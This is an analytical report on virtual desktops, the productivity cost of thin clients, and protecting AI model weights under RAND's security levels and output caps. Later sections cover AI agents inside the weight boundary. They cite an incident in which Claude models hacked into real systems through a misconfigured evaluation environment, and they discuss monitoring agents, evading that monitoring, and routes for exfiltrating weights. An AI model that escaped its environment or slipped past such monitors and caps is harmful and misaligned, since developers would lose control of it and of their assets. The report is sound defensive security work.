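*Limits of wide area thin client computing* found that thin clients could work acceptably from one side of the United States to the other, although products varied widely. The tests used Internet2, a fast research network, so someone at home on weak Wi-Fi might have a worse experience. Delay was often a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, so a company whose staff complain about slow desktops may gain more from moving the session hosts closer to them than from paying for faster connections.

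Network delay is only part of the delay the user feels, because preparing and displaying each picture takes time too. Arellano Usón, Magaña Lizarrondo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluation of RTT as an estimation of interactivity time for QoE evaluation* that network round-trip time alone is an insufficient measure of the user's experience. A better test measures the time from the click to the change on the laptop's screen.

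### Uber: faster builds with a local editor

Uber introduced Devpod, a remote development system, because its code had grown too large for laptops to handle comfortably. *Devpod* (2022) describes environments with up to 48 processor cores and 96 GB of memory. On average, they finished long, complex builds 2.5 times as fast as laptops and more typical builds 1.8 times as fast. More than 60 percent of Uber's software engineers had adopted the system by November 2022, and Uber describes the adoption as organic.

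This is good evidence that remote development can be popular, but weak evidence about streamed desktops. Most of Devpod's benefits come from fast servers and ready-made environments. Many of its users also run a local editor connected to the server, which avoids the typing delay of a streamed desktop but protects less against a compromised laptop.

Uber also wanted to make it easier to move files between laptops and Devpods, which a company protecting secrets would not want. Its figures therefore exclude the extra work caused by blocked copying and export reviews.

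The comparison has other weaknesses. Engineers who expected to benefit were probably the first to switch, so the remaining 40 percent might gain less. Uber also sped up some operations on laptops by changing how the laptops handled its code, so part of the gap was not due to where the work ran.

Uber reports problems too. Early web-based editors lagged, and later ones were unstable. Engineers could build Android apps quickly but couldn't connect a test phone or emulator to the remote environment. Uber now runs Devpods in five regions, including Mumbai and São Paulo, because typing becomes "sluggish and very unpleasant" if the delay is too long.

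DPE Summit's *Building in the Cloud with Remote Development*, a page promoting a conference talk, reports that LinkedIn cut build times from 10 minutes to 10 seconds, a much larger improvement than Uber's. A somewhat faster processor alone can't produce a sixtyfold improvement, and LinkedIn's environments come with much of the preparation already done. Uber's figure of 1.8 is safer for planning.

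### Google: 20,000 desktops on a new platform

Google's case is closer to VDI, since more than a quarter of its staff used virtual desktops hosted in its data centers. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes moving about 20,000 users to Google's cloud. The team tested the new system on about 100 people and then about 1,000 before inviting everyone else.

Google's move from one virtual desktop system to another reduced its support team's work. Urgent alerts fell by 95 percent. Other interruptions rose while the system was new, but eventually fell to a fifth of their earlier level. Users logged in about as often as before. The comparison didn't include laptops, so these figures don't show whether users were more productive on either system than on a laptop.

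Users disagreed about whether the new desktops were faster, even though Google's benchmarks showed that they were. Some may have had slow connections or unusual tasks that the benchmarks missed. Others may have disliked the change. A company needs both timings and user opinions, because either can mislead on its own.

At first, setting up a new desktop took three steps and three to five hours. Google fixed this by combining the steps, and its team concluded that they should have treated setup time as a requirement from the start. Google also let users return to their old desktops for 90 days, which made the move less risky for anyone whose work turned out to depend on something the new system lacked.

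### South Korea's retreat from network separation

After a cyberattack paralyzed several banks and broadcasters in 2013, South Korea imposed a stricter arrangement, requiring financial firms nationwide to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. According to *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026), the regulator announced in November 2026 that it would phase out the rules.

Complaints about lost productivity began before the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks. In its August 2024 reform plan, the country's Financial Services Commission acknowledged criticism that separation was inefficient and obstructed research and development (FSC, 2024). Firms now also argue that separation weakens their security because it keeps them from using outside AI services to detect attacks.

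The regulator granted temporary exemptions for AI security tools in June 2026, but only 20 of the 49 eligible firms applied, according to a lawmaker quoted in *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"* (도, 2026). The lawmaker blamed the cost of building a system that might be legal for only a year. The low number is therefore weak evidence of how much the firms would value permanent permission.

도 (2026) reports in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* that the first trials found AI could examine millions of lines of code for flaws within hours. The regulator then widened eligibility to 75 firms, of which 15 could take part. 도 (2026) reports in *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* that by December the regulator planned to lift the rules entirely only for firms with advanced security.

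The financial sector reported 40 security incidents at 37 companies in about five weeks from September 30. This count doesn't show that separation failed, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Park that separation had helped to stop intrusions from spreading to critical systems. He would keep different levels of separation for different systems.

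South Korea's experience shows that cutting a whole company off from the internet can become hard to sustain as more of its tools move to outside services. It doesn't show how much time each worker lost. A virtual desktop may not face the same resistance, since it can isolate the sensitive work and leave email and the web on the laptop.

### What six minutes a day costs

The cost of lost time is easy to calculate:

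staff × minutes lost per day ÷ 60 × working days × value of an hour

If 500 staff each lose six minutes a day, 230 days a year, and an hour of their work is worth $300, the loss is $3.45 million a year, or $575,000 for each daily minute lost.

Six minutes is an assumption, but ordinary problems could add up to that much. The table uses Uber's statement that its cloud provider's availability was capped at 99.5 percent. If a system were down for the other 0.5 percent of a 1,840-hour working year, each person would lose 9.2 hours. The remaining figures are illustrative.

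| Problem | Assumption | Minutes a day | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | Down for 0.5% of working hours | 2.4 | $1,380,000 |
| Delay | 450 slow movements, each losing a fifth of a second | 1.5 | $862,500 |
| Blocked copying | Three pieces of text to retype, 20 seconds each | 1.0 | $575,000 |
| Peripherals | Three minutes a week with a headset or USB device that won't connect | 0.6 | $345,000 |
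| Exports | Two and a half minutes a week filling in a request | 0.5 | $287,500 |
| Total | | 6.0 | $3,450,000 |

Outages are the largest item, but they may also be the easiest to reduce. Someone who can't open her virtual desktop can still answer email on her laptop, so she may lose only half the time. The export row counts time spent on the form but not days spent waiting for approval. The wait matters little if the user has other work, but a great deal if a customer is waiting.

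Licences and servers add to this cost. At AWS's starting price of $7 a month per user, isolated browsers for 500 people would cost $42,000 a year, about the same as losing four seconds of work per person per day. Full desktops cost more, and the price depends on their size and hours of use. If licences, servers and support came to $100 a month per person, the bill would be $600,000 a year, slightly more than the cost of losing one minute per person per day.

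The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario | Net annual cost |
|---|---|
| Six minutes lost, $300 an hour, $100 a month per desktop | $4.05 million |
| Desktops cost $200 a month | $4.65 million |
| Staff lose three minutes a day | $2.33 million |
| An hour is worth $136 | $2.16 million |
| 200 of the staff each save eight minutes a day on builds | $2.21 million |
| Only 50 people use virtual desktops | $0.41 million |

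The time lost and the value of an hour affect the result far more than the price of the desktops. The $136 figure comes from The Pragmatic Engineer, which assumes that a team of four software engineers costs $1 million a year. At 1,840 hours a year each, that is $136 an hour. A company might still use $300 if its staff are better paid or produce much more than they cost.

The saving on builds is based on the assumption that 200 developers each wait 18 minutes a day for their laptops to finish builds, and that remote machines are 1.8 times as fast, which would cut each developer's wait to ten minutes. Developers whose code already builds on a server would save no time, and others may do something useful while they wait.

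Making it easier for people to join and leave the company saves less than one might expect. If 100 people join each year and each starts work a day sooner, the company gains 800 hours, worth $240,000. Losing 25 seconds a day per person would cancel out that gain.

Buyers should check how published estimates treat lost time. Forrester Consulting (2024) examined the return on investment from Google's Cloud Workstations, but Google commissioned the study. Buyers can use such a study to help list what to count, but they should put in their own numbers.

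The company must then compare the cost with the harm it expects to prevent. Coinbase expects its data theft to cost up to $400 million. If the company faced a loss that large, spending $4.05 million a year would pay off once it cut the annual chance of such a theft by about one percentage point. The spending is much easier to justify if only the people who handle the most sensitive data use virtual desktops, because the cost falls in proportion to the number of users while most of the protection may remain.

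### A pilot that can measure the loss

A two-week trial of the desktops with a dozen developers can reveal serious problems, but it can't measure a loss of six minutes a day. Suppose the loss varies from person to person with a standard deviation of ten minutes a day. With 12 people, the average would be uncertain by about six minutes either way, so a real loss of six minutes could easily look like no loss.

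The robot company could instead run an eight-week pilot with 24 developers and 16 designers. Designers make up a large share of the group because delay is likely to affect them most. To estimate the average for the whole company, it should weight the results to match its 150 developers and 30 designers. That estimate would be uncertain by about three and a half minutes either way.

The company should pair people who do similar work at a similar distance from the servers. One person in each pair, chosen at random, uses a virtual desktop for the first four weeks while the other works as usual, and then they swap. This compares each person with herself as well as with a colleague. The company should analyze the first week after each switch separately, because people will still be learning.

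Choosing only volunteers would make the results overly favorable. For comparison, the company can use teams that already work on local files, or give both groups realistic files that contain nothing sensitive. It shouldn't put extra sensitive data on laptops just to create a comparison.

*Quality of experience in remote virtual desktop services* (Casas, Seufert and colleagues, 2013) reports controlled tests in which 52 people used a Citrix system with different delays and bandwidths, and compares their behavior with how people use ordinary desktops. The robot company could run a smaller version by adding 25, 50 and 100 ms of delay for an hour each, without telling participants which setting is on. That would show how far from the servers its staff can work.

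During the pilot, the company should measure:

- **Task times.** Once a week, each person does the same kinds of short task: editing a document, fixing a known fault in some code, or rotating a model and measuring a part. The details should change each week so that people can't memorize the answers.
- **Response time.** Software or a high-speed camera records the time from a click to the change on the laptop's screen. The slowest 5 percent of responses matter as much as the average, since a desktop that freezes for two seconds every few minutes can have a respectable average.
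- **Interruptions.** The company counts outages, dropped sessions, failed pastes and calls to the help desk, and asks how much work each one cost.
- **Export delays.** It records when someone requests an export, when the file leaves and whether anyone was idle in between.
- **Workarounds.** An anonymous weekly survey asks whether people photographed a screen, used a personal account or borrowed someone's login to get their work done. Nobody will answer honestly if managers try to identify them.

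Counts of lines of code and finished documents are poor measures over eight weeks, because one large project can hide the effect of the virtual desktop. Timed tasks are more precise but artificial. If the counts and the timed tasks disagree, the company should look at what people were working on before it trusts either.

### Deciding when to stop

The company should set its limits before the pilot, or it may explain away bad results after spending the money. It can calculate the main limit from the cost model. If an hour of staff time is worth $100, losing one minute a day across 180 users costs $69,000 a year. The desktops, at $100 a month each, cost another $216,000 a year.

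Suppose the company thinks that the theft of its control software would cost $40 million, and that the desktops would cut the annual chance of theft by two percentage points. The protection is then worth $800,000 a year. The money left after paying for the desktops would cover about eight and a half minutes of lost work time per person per day.

With an uncertainty of three and a half minutes either way, a measured loss of five minutes or less would be acceptable even at the top of its range. A loss of more than 12 minutes would be too high even at the bottom of its range, so the company should stop. If the loss is between these two figures, the company should fix the biggest problem and run the pilot for longer with more people.

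An average can hide a large loss of time in one group. If the developers lose two minutes and the designers lose 25, the company should go ahead with the arrangement for the developers and find the designers faster machines, closer servers or another way of working.

The company should pause the pilot at once if a channel it meant to block turns out to be open, or if the system loses someone's work. It should also pause if more than one participant in ten admits to a workaround involving sensitive files in the same week, because the desktops may then be leading people to move data to less protected places.

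If the pilot succeeds, the company can follow Google's example and expand in stages, letting people return to their old setup if their work breaks. It should keep repeating a few of the timed tasks after the launch, because a new security setting or a busier server can add minutes to everyone's day without causing a failure that anyone would report.

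## Fitting the arrangement to people who work with model weights

The weights of a large AI model are usually stored on a cluster, a group of linked servers with many GPUs, rather than on laptops. Researchers control the cluster by sending commands from their own machines, so giving them virtual desktops doesn't, by itself, change who can copy the weights.

A researcher at an AI developer whose account can read the weights can send them to an internet storage service with a one-line command. She could type it on a laptop or in a virtual desktop, and only controls around the cluster would stop her.

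A virtual desktop protects material related to the weights, such as training code, experiment notes and the SSH key for the cluster, by keeping it off the user's laptop.

Thiergart (2025) said in *Security* that researchers at some AI companies still kept model weights on laptops, though she expected the practice to decline. She co-leads a group of about 40 people trying to make the highest level of AI security possible. A developer with weights on its laptops should move them to servers before spending anything on virtual desktops.

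### What each job requires

People who work on a model need to see different things and run different commands. The data sizes below are illustrative.

An engineer who runs training monitors how fast the model's errors fall, how busy the GPUs are and whether a server has failed. If the cluster reports 200 such measurements every ten seconds, at four bytes each, it sends about 288 KB an hour. She also has to start and stop the run, change its settings and restart it from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

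She can do all this without reading any weights. But the training program reads and rewrites every weight, so anyone who can change the program can make it copy them. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code. It adds a delay of at least 24 hours to defend against state attackers, so that someone who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

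Evaluators send questions to the model and score its answers. Ten thousand answers of 2,000 characters each come to 20 MB. If a program on the cluster scores them, the evaluator may need only the scores and a sample of 100 answers, which come to about 210 KB.

A model can also return the probability it gave to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, that list takes up 200 KB for each token generated. These lists can help an attacker reconstruct part of the model, so evaluators shouldn't receive them by default.

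Evaluations that let the model use tools or attack practice networks need a separate environment with no route to the weights or the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards against hacking, got into real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because another organization's evaluation environment was misconfigured. Virtual desktops for the evaluators wouldn't have helped, because the models made the connections themselves.

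Debugging is harder to restrict because a debugger displays what is in a program's memory, and a running model's memory contains the weights. Engineers usually need only the error message, the line of code that failed, and a summary of about 100 bytes for each block of numbers, with details such as its dimensions, average and number of invalid values. Some systems also save a program's memory to a file when it crashes. That file may include the weights, so it should stay on the cluster.

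Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. They often study activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer produces about 2 MB of activations for each token, or 2 GB for a 1,000-token document.

Activations can reveal a model's weights. Many steps in a model multiply a table of weights *W* by a list of inputs *x* to get a list of outputs *y* = *Wx*. If the table has 10,000 columns, someone who records *x* and *y* for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs can solve for every weight in it. Bulk activations therefore need the same limits as the weights.

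An operator who moves a checkpoint to another data center needs to see the least information but has to run the most dangerous command. She needs only a few hundred bytes, which give the file's name, size and destination, and a checksum to confirm the copy is exact. Her command sends the whole model over a link built to carry it, which takes 80 seconds per terabyte at 100 Gbit/s.

### RAND's levels as a framework

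RAND sorts protections for weights into five security levels. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and each level up to SL5 is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. RAND describes the levels as rough benchmarks rather than a compliance standard.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main rules for reaching the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; access from the internal network or a VPN, with a hardware security key |
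| SL3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Every interface to the weights restricted in at least one approved way |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Hardware limits on output; simple, single-purpose hardware on every outside connection |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | For research, a completely isolated network that people use in person |

A virtual desktop fits easily into SL2. At SL3, even authorized staff can no longer read the weights directly, and RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working.

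One is a set of functions that security staff have reviewed. For ordinary use, a function takes in text and returns text. For further training, RAND describes one function that runs the model forward and returns the final layer's results, and another that passes corrections backward. Reviewers have to consider how someone could use each function to steal weights. Even a function that returns one chosen weight is dangerous, because a program could call it for every weight in turn. Letting researchers write their own loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) is just as risky, because a researcher could define the loss as the value of a particular weight.

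Alternatively, researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns only a limited amount of data. RAND calls for a limit on the total amount returned, which this report refers to as an output cap.

The last option is an isolated network in a secured room. People there can run any code and look at as much output as they want, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring storage devices in or out.

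RAND also limits how many people can use the riskier routes. It allows 100 people to run their own code under an output cap, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies of the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

Many existing ways of working fit none of the three options. RAND's example is popular software for debugging and interpretability research, because it provides full access to the weights. Opening the same software in a virtual desktop wouldn't remove that access. The developer has to rebuild the tool around reviewed functions, run it under an output cap or move it into the isolated room.

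### Checking the output caps

RAND illustrates the output cap with several numbers that are inconsistent for a one-terabyte model. It suggests a total of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, a server interface limited to 400 KB an hour, and a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. For SL4, it suggests 5 percent a year across all connections. The table shows how long a thief who could use the full allowance would need to steal the weights under each limit. The last column follows RAND's advice to treat the useful size as at most a tenth of the file.

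| Limit | Data out per year | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take a useful 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1 percent a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5 percent a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 quotas of 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

The quotas are the weak point. One researcher using her full quota would need more than eight years to take 100 GB, but 50 colluding researchers, or one attacker who had taken over their accounts, would need two months. The quotas combined allow 60 times as much data as the 1 percent total.

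A monthly quota is even weaker without an hourly limit. Fifty accounts could each send 1 GB on January 31 and another on February 1, taking 100 GB in two days.

RAND estimates that a person can take in 100 bits a second, which is why an output cap might be tolerable. Readers may mistake this figure for a conversion of 400 KB an hour, which is about 890 bits a second.

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, suggested that the cap could also be 100 bits a second. That would let out only about 0.4 GB a year through each interface.

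The safest way to combine these numbers is to set one total and divide it among the researchers. With a 1 percent cap, 50 researchers would share 10 GB a year, or about 17 MB a month each. A person reading at 100 bits a second for eight hours a day would take in about 7 MB a month, so her share would be more than she could read.

RAND advises applying the size discount when setting the cap as well. A cap of one percent of 100 GB would give each researcher only 1.7 MB a month, about a quarter of what she could read, so she would notice the limit.

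### Why a streamed screen breaks the SL4 limit

At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, for example through a cable that can't carry data any faster, so an attacker who takes over the server's software can't raise it. The SL4 limit also covers all continuous connections out of the protected setup, while the SL3 limit covers only some interfaces. RAND gives 5 percent as an example and says that setting the number properly needs more research.

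For a one-terabyte model, 5 percent is 50 GB a year. Spread evenly, that is about 12.7 kbit/s, slower than an old dial-up modem.

If the virtual desktop runs inside the protected setup, its video stream counts toward that limit. At 5 Mbit/s, one researcher's stream would reach the yearly limit on the third working day. Over a working year of 230 eight-hour days, it would carry about 4.1 TB, some 80 times the limit.

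Neither a simpler screen image nor a larger model solves the problem. A desktop averaging only 100 kbit/s would still send 83 GB a year. A single 5 Mbit/s desktop would fit under a 5 percent cap only if the model were about 83 TB.

The hardware limit is valuable because it counts every bit, and exempting the screen would leave the developer relying on software again. The argument for an exemption is that pictures carry much less stolen data than their bandwidth suggests. At the rate Wei measured, one desktop would leak about 19 GB in a working year, which is under the cap. But three desktops would exceed it, and someone else may find a faster method.

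Remote desktops have another problem at SL4, where RAND wants every outside connection to pass through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary programs and accepts only a few kinds of request. A remote desktop gateway is a large, general-purpose program, and attackers repeatedly broke into such gateways in 2026.

Public services also reach this limit. In 2024 Nevo estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits a day, or 12.5 GB, which would exhaust a 50 GB allowance within four days. The developer should therefore give researchers their own copy of the weights with a separate limit, because public traffic could otherwise hide a leak that came through research access.

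### Desktops outside the boundary or screens inside it

A developer that wants both SL4 protection and usable screens has to choose which side of the boundary the desktop is on.

If the researcher's virtual desktop is outside the cluster, it holds her code, notes and plotting software but no weights. It can reach the cluster only through a narrow text interface. For example, she might request evaluation 12 on checkpoint 40 and get back a table of scores. The screen image sent to her laptop can be as detailed as she likes, because any cluster data on the desktop has already passed through the narrow interface.

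The interface has to limit how much data it sends. Nevo gives the example of a plot, which might take 100 KB as an image, or 15 minutes' allowance at 400 KB an hour. If the cluster sends the 500 numbers behind the plot and the desktop draws it, the transfer takes 2 KB, or 18 seconds' allowance. At SL4's 12.7 kbit/s, about 125 people could read text nonstop at 100 bits a second each.

This arrangement is less flexible at SL4 than at SL3. Under an SL3 output cap, researchers can send in their own code. RAND's SL4 hardware accepts only simple requests to run the model or, if necessary, train it, so researchers working from outside have to wait for the security team to add any new kind of analysis.

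If the screen and its cable are inside the boundary, the researcher works in a guarded room. She can run any code and rotate any graph, with no output cap. Even at the rate Wei measured, a hidden phone would need about 50 years of working days to copy a terabyte from the screen, but a memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold that much. The room's security depends on keeping such devices out and disabling the ports they would plug into.

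| | Desktop outside | Screen inside |
|---|---|---|
| What she can run | Reviewed requests at SL4; her own code at SL3 | Anything |
| What she can see | Text and small sets of numbers | Anything |
| Where she works | Any site the company allows | The guarded room |
| Likeliest failure | A request turns out to leak weights | Someone carries out a storage device |
| Work it suits | Evaluation and routine training | Difficult debugging and some interpretability |

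RAND considers the isolated room promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale. Distance is part of the problem, since Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get engineers to move to data centers in the desert. A room near the office, connected to the data center by a dedicated encrypted line, would spare them the move. But it would then be part of the protected setup and need the same guards and restrictions as the data center.

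The room's security can't depend on trusting the people in it. Nevo argues that no chief executive has 50 employees who are each at least 98 percent certain not to steal the weights. Even if each of the 50 were 98 percent certain not to, the chance that nobody would steal them is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. With ten people, it is 82 percent. The calculation assumes people decide independently, but it is still a good argument for admitting ten people instead of the 50 that RAND allows at SL3, and for searching all ten.

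A terabyte would take 20 years to transfer under the SL4 limit, so a checkpoint needs a separate route that is normally disconnected. Two people could connect a fast link for one approved transfer and unplug it afterwards. The file would be encrypted so that only the destination's servers could open it.

### Rules for the ideas on the screen

The narrow interface protects the weights, but users can still see training recipes and research notes on the desktop outside it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a parallel scale for these algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5, whose rules restrict the desktop much more directly.

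ISL3, which is meant to stop organized criminals and insiders, calls for controls on screenshots, printing and copying to unmanaged devices. It also bans personal devices from AI research, so researchers can't use their own laptops even if they could connect through a remote desktop.

At ISL4, researchers may connect only from a small number of approved, fixed offices, not from homes, hotels or shared workspaces. The virtual desktop is still useful for connecting one approved office to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also ban AI coding assistants that send data to outside vendors.

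ISL5 allows no remote work on insights. Researchers have to be on secured company premises, and the developer may require them to live on site.

A developer can choose different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights with ISL2 for insights. Researchers could then open their desktops from home on managed laptops, while the hardware limit protected the weights. If the developer raised its insights to ISL4, the same researchers would have to come to an approved office, but the interface to the weights could stay the same.

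### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of how it protects weights. In May 2025 Anthropic named limits on outgoing bandwidth, control of the software on employees' devices and two-person authorization among its measures. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic added more detail:

- Only approved devices that the company manages can sign in to systems containing weights, and only approved software can run on employees' devices.
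- A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights.
- Staff with privileged cloud access have to sign in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the login is valid.
- Network limits slow the transfer of data out of sensitive environments.

These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL2 and SL3. Anthropic gives no figure for the bandwidth limit, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take.

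Anthropic calls this level of protection ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, whereas Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop, and defines them as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The controls may slow such a person down, but Anthropic doesn't claim they would stop one of its own researchers. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes whether the company meets even its narrower commitments.

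Anthropic has changed its account of weight security since February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the later report, attributes changes throughout that report, including in the appendix on weight security, to concern about AI hacking. The list above is therefore best read as a record of practice early in the year.

Anthropic's practice doesn't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind do. Someone assessing any of the three should ask how many people can run their own code on the weights, how much data can leave in a year across all accounts, and whether hardware or software enforces that limit.

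### AI agents inside the boundary

AI agents now do some of the work that researchers used to do by hand. In April 2026 Anthropic reported heavy internal use of its Claude Mythos Preview model for coding, data generation and other agentic tasks. An agent that writes training code can affect what happens on the machines that hold the weights, though heavy use for coding doesn't establish that agents work on those machines directly.

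An agent could make a strict output cap much easier to work under. It could read 10 GB of logs inside the boundary, find the server that caused a training run to fail and send out a 2 KB explanation. An AI developer can run its own model inside the boundary, so the ISL4 ban on outside coding assistants hinders it less than it would other companies.

The same agent also increases what an attacker can do. Malware on a researcher's laptop can already type commands into her session. If she directs an agent with broad permissions, the malware only needs to type a request, and the agent may do hours of skilled work to carry it out. The agent could also misbehave without any attacker. Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat.

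Monitoring agents is difficult because they do so much. In February, Anthropic described an AI supervisor that checks the work of its employees' agents. For more than 90 percent of employees, it checked at least 10 percent of their agents' code edits and commands. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other AI models filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In early tests, the supervisor caught between 91 and 100 percent of simulated attacks, but attacks designed to evade it may succeed more often.

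Coverage can also fail entirely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists an instance from Anthropic's August report in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

An agent should have its own account and send its results through the same output cap as everyone else. It shouldn't be able to copy checkpoints or change the cap. Its approval shouldn't count toward a two-person rule, because if it did, an attacker who controlled the agent would need to fool only one person.

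### Is the protection worth the lost work?

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output caps. Some considered them extremely useful and thought developers could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would do severe harm. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

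The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about insights disagreed less than this suggests. Whether they wanted strong security or stressed its expense, they generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular organization.

Supporters of strict limits can argue that if people absorb only 100 bits a second when reading, most of the data that now leaves a cluster is waste, and better tools could remove it. Opponents reply that researchers don't know in advance what they will need to see. Nevo says that some employees complained in interviews about being restricted to preapproved code. Thiergart favors the highest security level but still thinks that the extreme separation of information typical of secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity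 too much.

A budget can test part of this dispute. Suppose the developer has 15 evaluators, 10 people who debug the model and 10 interpretability researchers, plus one training run always in progress. It sets an annual cap of 10 GB, which is 1 percent of one terabyte.

| Use | Assumption | Data per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training measurements | 288 KB an hour, shared by all the training engineers | 2.5 GB |
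| Evaluation | 15 people, each receiving five 210 KB reports a day | 3.6 GB |
| Debugging | 10 people, each receiving 1 MB a day | 2.3 GB |
| Interpretability | 10 people sharing what is left | 1.6 GB |

Each interpretability researcher would get about 700 KB a day, enough for roughly 350 plots of 2 KB. With that cap, the supporters seem to be right, provided that somebody builds the tools.

If the developer applies the tenfold discount, however, the cap falls to 1 GB, and the training measurements alone exceed it. Reporting them once a minute would cut them to 0.4 GB, leaving the other 35 people about 70 KB a day each, or 18 full screens of text. Someone investigating an unfamiliar fault could use that up in a morning, which is the kind of harm the opponents have in mind.

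The isolated room also takes up researchers' time. If ten researchers each lose an hour a day getting to it and through its checks, at $300 an hour, the loss is $690,000 a year. Nevo values the weights at hundreds of millions of dollars at least. If they are worth $300 million, the room would pay for itself by cutting the annual chance of theft by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is easy to justify for ten people who need free access to the weights, but hard for evaluators who can do their work with a table of scores.

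### A setup for each role

The setup below is for a developer that wants SL3 protection now and may need SL4 later. It assumes ISL3 for insights, so everyone uses a managed device, and desktops have screen-capture and clipboard controls. All the virtual desktops are outside the boundary around the weights.

| Role | Where the person works | What comes out of the boundary | What needs a second person's approval |
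|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Virtual desktop | Scores and a sample of answers | New scoring code |
| Training engineer | Virtual desktop | Measurements and failure alerts | Any change to the training program |
| Engineer debugging the model | Virtual desktop, with the isolated room for hard faults | Error messages and summaries | Attaching a debugger to a running model |
| Interpretability researcher | Virtual desktop for writing code and drawing plots; isolated room for reading weights or activations freely | Numbers for plots, under the output cap | Any new type of output |
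| Checkpoint operator | Dedicated workstation in a company office | File name, confirmation code and status | Every full copy, with a senior executive among the approvers |
| AI agent | Server inside the boundary | Short reports, under the same cap as people | Code changes, which a person has to approve |

Evaluators are the best group to start with, because they lose the least. Before the developer enforces a cap, it can spend a month measuring how much data each role takes out of the cluster. A researcher who receives 5 GB a day may be downloading activations to make plots, and the developer could give her a program that computes the plots on the cluster before the cap takes effect.

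Training engineers need a fast way to deal with emergencies. If a run fails at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty should be able to use her virtual desktop to pause it or restart it from a checkpoint without waiting for approval, because neither command releases any weights. Changing the program does need approval, so a second engineer has to be on call.

For debugging and interpretability, the developer should record why people go to the isolated room. If six people go there in a month to look for the same kind of invalid number, the security team can review a function that reports it to the virtual desktop, so that the room stays free for work that needs to be done there.

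There should be only a few checkpoint operators, perhaps four, so that two are available when others are away. Their workstations need the same restrictions as other administrators', and they shouldn't also maintain the output cap.

To move to SL4, the developer would have to replace the software cap with a hardware limit and let the virtual desktops send only fixed requests. This would hardly affect evaluators, but interpretability researchers who run their own code from their desktops would have to do that work in the room. The developer should therefore plan for more seats there before making the change.

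At every security level, the developer should test the boundary with a file of random numbers the size of the real weights. A tester with a researcher's account tries to move the file out through every permitted route, including an AI agent, and records how much leaves in a day. For SL4, RAND also suggests running a program inside the boundary that keeps trying to contact an internet address. If a message ever reaches that address, the developer has found a hole without losing any weights.
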